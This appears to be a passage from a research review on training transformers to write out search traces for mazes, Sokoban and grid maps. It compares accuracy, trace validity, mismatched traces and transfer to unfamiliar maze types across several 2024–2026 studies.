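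On the same kind of reachability problem, a two-layer model with latent lookahead was right 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 80.5 per cent for a model with ordinary next-token training. Giving the ordinary model blank tokens for extra computation raised its accuracy only to 82.5 per cent. On small Sudoku puzzles, a two-layer model with latent lookahead scored 93.5 per cent, while a 32-layer model with ordinary training scored 80.0 per cent, so depth alone doesn't explain the gain.

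The evidence for mazes is much weaker. On seven-by-seven mazes, accuracy rose from 18.5 to 21.5 per cent, a difference of six mazes in a test set of 200. All the models did poorly, perhaps because they were trained on only 3,600 mazes. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to pretrained language models, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and the models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead at all.

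## Does writing the search out help on unfamiliar mazes?

Training a model to write out a search before its route helps a lot on mazes like the training mazes, but much less reliably on unfamiliar ones. Some models write long, correct searches on one type of maze and fail on nearly every maze of another type. Written searches copied from the wrong maze can help as much as correct ones, so better accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses what it has written. In principle, two layers are enough to write out a depth-first search, though small models trained to do so had more trouble with larger graphs.

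### Training on a written search

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers to imitate A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each step it takes the open cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps remaining. For mazes, the estimate was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Walls fill whole cells in these mazes.

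In a small example, the start is (0,2) and the goal is (1,0). "Create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's coordinates, then g and h, both marked with a c for cost.

| Written step | What the algorithm is doing |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | lists the start, an estimated three steps from the goal |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | explores from the start |
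| create 0 1 c1 c2 | finds the only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | explores from there |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | finds one way on |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | finds another, with the same total of 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | explores the first of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | finds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | stops |

The model then writes the route (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0). The trace also includes cell (1,1), which the search explored but the route doesn't use. In larger mazes, such exploration can make up most of the trace, which is why traces run to thousands of tokens.

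Even with a tenth of the training examples, models that wrote out A*'s search trace found optimal routes more often than larger models that wrote only the route. The trace-writing models reproduced the trace token for token on more than 90 per cent of test mazes.

Lehnert and colleagues then trained the model to write shorter traces for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They sampled 32 answers to each training puzzle, kept the shortest if it reached an optimal solution and its trace was shorter than the original, and trained the model further on the results. After three rounds, the model, now called Searchformer, solved 93.7 per cent of test puzzles optimally, up from 90.8, with traces 26.8 per cent shorter than A*'s. It was no longer imitating A*, so the benefit of writing out the search did not depend on following A* exactly. A route-only model of the same size solved 86.8 per cent, but one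 about 17 times larger solved 92.2 per cent, so at least on Sokoban, a larger model could close most of the gap without a trace.

The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes. These results therefore leave open what happens on other types.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested both the validity of the traces and transfer to other mazes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 30×30 mazes. A program replayed every written trace and rejected it at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that was not on the open list. The researchers scored the route separately, counting it as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it was not the shortest.

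They built a second training set by shuffling the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its correct route, but the trace before that route described a search of another maze, with a different start and goal.

Three of the test generators (Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search) make mazes that are trees, with no loops. The drunkard's walk makes caves with open chambers and loops, and Searchformer's generator fills 30 to 50 per cent of the cells with walls at random. The table gives the percentage of correct routes on 1,000 mazes of each type.

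| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct trace | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, mismatched trace | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct trace | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, mismatched trace | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

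The model trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces does not seem to have learned A* in a general form, because A* works on any maze and the model solved none of the caves or random-wall mazes. It did solve most Kruskal mazes, and at least 97 per cent of its correct routes on Wilson and Kruskal mazes follow a valid trace. But Kruskal mazes are a mild test of transfer, because all three tree generators place their corridors on the same regular lattice within the grid, and the model may depend on where walls usually are.

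The models trained on mismatched traces wrote no valid traces, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct ones, and often better. Their advantage on random-wall mazes held up across training runs with different starting weights.

A mismatched trace carries no information about the maze in the prompt, so the model has to work out the route internally from the maze's description. The route-only model was trained on the same descriptions and routes but solved only a tenth of the Wilson mazes. Traces may help by providing thousands of register tokens for storing intermediate results, or the network may learn useful facts about grids by predicting them, such as which cells are next to each other. In the latent-lookahead experiments, blank tokens helped only slightly, which is weak evidence against the first explanation, but those models were much smaller.

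Mixing the two kinds of trace gave worse results than using either alone. In a smaller experiment on 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy dipped as the share of mismatched traces rose, then recovered as that share approached 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the trace means. That fits the dip but doesn't explain what the network does with the pattern.

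Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the accuracy of the model with correct traces on random-wall mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent. But the share of its correct routes that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The equivalent Wilson model's traces stayed valid, so this decline isn't inevitable, though that model still solved no random-wall mazes.

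A pretrained model gave a noticeably different result. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written as English sentences, correct traces beat mismatched ones on all five types:

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct trace | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
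| Mismatched trace | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe this as largely consistent with their other results, because mismatched traces still brought a large gain over the model before fine-tuning. But training on routes alone also brought a large gain, and it beat mismatched traces on four of the five maze types. In this model, the content of the trace evidently mattered on depth-first mazes, but on caves the model did better with no trace. Qwen may already have been trained on mazes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

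### Does a longer trace mean a harder maze?

A* takes more steps on a harder maze, so a model that runs A* should write a longer trace for it. Palod, Stechly and colleagues tested this in *Performative Thinking?* (September 2025) on a model trained in the same way on 500,000 Wilson mazes. The model solved 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out Wilson mazes.

Given two of those mazes, the model almost always wrote a longer trace for the harder one, as measured by the number of operations A* needs. Valmeekam and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between trace length and difficulty. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few traces were far too long. On random-wall mazes, both correlations were close to zero, at 0.02.

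The model also solved only five of 100 grids with no obstacles, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a maze is from the training mazes, and attribute the match on familiar ones to approximate recall. The first claim fits the evidence well, but the evidence doesn't require the second, because a model that had learned to carry out A*'s steps only on Wilson-style layouts would produce the same correlations. More than 97 per cent of the correct routes on Wilson mazes did follow a valid trace, which is consistent with that alternative.

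Even on the familiar type of maze, the model did worse when the search was longer than those in its training data. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes in that range, 35.0 per cent of those needing up to 500 tokens more, and 16.2 per cent of those needing 500 to 1,000 more. Among its correct routes, the share with valid traces fell from 87.9 to 51.8 per cent, so it also followed the steps of A* less reliably on longer searches.

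### Leaving the search to a stack

One way to avoid this problem is to take most of the search away from the model. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, propose what they call chain of computation, in which a program runs the model in a loop and keeps the results in an external memory, the structured context window. The model receives only the part of the memory it needs for the current step. For mazes, the memory is a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the top item, and the loop carries out a depth-first search:

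1. The program takes the top grid from the stack. The grid marks the walls, the goal, the current cell and the path that led to it.
2. If the current cell is the goal, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a new copy of the grid for each free neighbouring cell that is not already on the path, with the current cell moved there.
4. The program puts the copies on the stack. If the model wrote none, the next grid on the stack comes from an earlier fork, so the search backtracks automatically.

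The model has to check four neighbouring cells and copy a grid with a couple of changes. The input marks the current cell and those neighbours as the only cells that may change. The model never selects a branch, stores an unexplored one or computes where to return.

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained a small model on 120 mazes, 40 each of 11×11, 21×21 and 31×31, with 100 searches per maze. They tested it on 45 unseen mazes of the same sizes, with ten searches in each. The model completed every search on the two smaller sizes and 149 of 150 on the largest. The result on the largest size is impressive because a search of a 31×31 maze generated 242 cells on average, so one mistake per thousand cells would have made about a fifth of those searches fail.

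Their argument for the design is that errors accumulate when a model has to read its whole history. If each step fails with probability ε and the model recovers from a mistake with probability at most c, the long-run chance of being wrong is at least

1 − c/(c + ε).

With ε at 0.001 and c at 0.01, that is about 9 per cent. The structured window keeps ε constant, whereas in their analysis a growing history pushes it towards the error rate of random guessing as the search becomes very long. Searchformer's predecessors read their whole history and still wrote thousands of tokens without an error on most mazes, so a growing history is not always harmful at practical lengths.

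All the test mazes were trees, like the training mazes. Because the model's task is so local, the model might well transfer to other layouts, but the search program around it would work less well in mazes with loops. Each grid marks only the cells on the current path, so the program could explore the same cells repeatedly by different routes.

Futuhi and Sturtevant put Qwen3.5-9B, a model about 778 times larger, in the same loop, and it failed every search, usually at the first step. They prompted it without training it on the task, and it lacked the special markings, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of training than about the effect of model size.

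### Larger maps and longer detours

Written steps help language models on larger maps if the steps keep track of position. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text and images, on 1,000 maps between 3×3 and 6×6. The player has to reach a treasure without stepping into a hole. The table gives percentage accuracy for maps described by coordinates. A distant goal is at least six rows or columns away, compared with at most five in training.

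| What the model writes before its answer | 3×3 to 6×6 | 7×7 to 10×10 | 7×7 to 10×10, distant goal | 10×10 throughout, distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 60 | 7 | 0 |
| A reason for each move | 91 | 59 | 9 | 0 |
| The coordinates after each move | 93 | 88 | 75 | 36 |
| Both | 95 | 92 | 83 | 55 |
| An A* search | 98 | 89 | 74 | 62 |

For the last column, the researchers placed the small training maps inside 10×10 grids, so that only the distance was new.

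Writing down the new position after each move helped with distant goals, but explaining each move in words did not. Only the A* trace contains a search with abandoned branches, while the other formats follow a single correct route. Even so, a format combining reasons and coordinates beat A* on the larger maps. Adding every shortest route for the same 1,000 training maps raised its accuracy on distant goals from 83 to 91 per cent, and from 55 to 85 per cent when all maps were 10×10. More varied examples therefore mattered at least as much as whether the model wrote out a search or only the route.

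This is less surprising given how easy the larger maps are. Each cell had only a 10 per cent chance of being a hole, so a model could usually head for the treasure and step around any holes in the way. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore made maps on which even the shortest route needs at least three of the four directions, so it must move away from the treasure at some point. On larger maps of this kind, accuracy was 48 per cent with an A* trace and 22 per cent with reasons and coordinates. When the route needed all four directions, accuracy fell to 17 and 2 per cent. Writing the search out was more useful where simply heading for the treasure failed, but it was far from reliable. The models almost never solved maps whose routes had at least eight turns.

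Adding 1,000 training maps that needed moves in four directions raised the A* model's score on larger maps of that kind from 17 to 55 per cent. It also improved the model's results on routes with many turns, although the model had not been trained specifically on those. The original training maps had evidently required too few detours for the model to learn to make them.

Maps given as images were harder. Without a trace, accuracy was 74 per cent on familiar sizes but 1 per cent on larger maps with a distant goal, where written reasons raised it only to 3 per cent. Neuhaus and colleagues also retrained Mirage, a model that produces internal representations of helper images before it answers. Its accuracy was 77 per cent when the helper images were shuffled between training examples and 76 per cent when they were not. As with the mismatched traces, the content of the intermediate steps seemed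 not to matter.

### The same maze as a list or a drawing

The way a prompt describes a maze can matter as much as the maze's size. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models, without fine-tuning, on mazes from 5×5 to 9×9, presented either as lists of connected cells or as grids drawn in characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no examples.

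| Model | 5×5 list, direct answer | 5×5 list, steps first | 5×5 drawing, steps first | 9×9 list, steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 34 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 78 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 30 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 30 | 32 | 8 |

Writing steps first greatly improved three of the models' results on mazes given as lists of connections. A path-finding procedure that worked on any description of a maze should have helped with drawings too. But with drawings, the models also had to convert the picture into connections, and they may have failed at that rather than at the search.

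The scoring also makes the figures hard to interpret. The mazes contained loops, and an answer counted only if it matched one reference route exactly, so a model could lose credit for another valid route. On drawings, all four models scored between 26 and 34 per cent on 5×5 mazes when they wrote out the steps first, and between 8 and 16 per cent on 7×7 mazes. Such similar scores from such different models suggest that the format or the scoring may have limited their performance.

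Stronger models did much better in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026). At a low-effort setting, GPT-5.5 solved 92 mazes, using about 1,100 tokens per solved maze. Gemini 3 Flash solved 53, although it used about 7,200 hidden reasoning tokens per maze. Claude Opus 4.7 needed between 13,000 and 17,000 tokens per solved maze. Using more tokens did not mean solving more mazes. Newer models have since replaced all three.

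The same tests included mazes with no route to the goal. In a small sample, one model correctly identified all three of these mazes, but it also said that a maze with a 41-step route had none. Correctly calling a maze impossible therefore doesn't prove that a model searched exhaustively, because a model that calls difficult mazes impossible will sometimes be right.

### What a trace, a route and a new maze type establish

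A valid trace is good evidence that a model can carry out the steps of A* on that maze, because hundreds of steps have to be right. But it doesn't show that the route comes from those steps. In about 8 per cent of the answers from the Wilson model with correct traces, the trace was valid, but the model then wrote a different route from the one found in the trace.

Editing the trace would be a more direct test. In the small example at the start, cells (0,0) and (1,1) are equally good. If we change the trace to close (1,1) instead of (0,0), the model's route should go through (1,1) if the model reads it from the trace, and should stay the same if the model computes it from the maze description.

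A correct route is weaker evidence about the method, since a model can produce one after a valid written search, an invalid one or none. Success on a new type of maze is better evidence of a general procedure, provided the likely shortcuts fail there. They fail on the maps with forced detours but may work on Kruskal's mazes. Even a general procedure may differ from the search the model writes out. The model trained on random walls and mismatched traces solved 95.4 per cent of the caves, a type of maze it had never encountered, without writing a single valid search.
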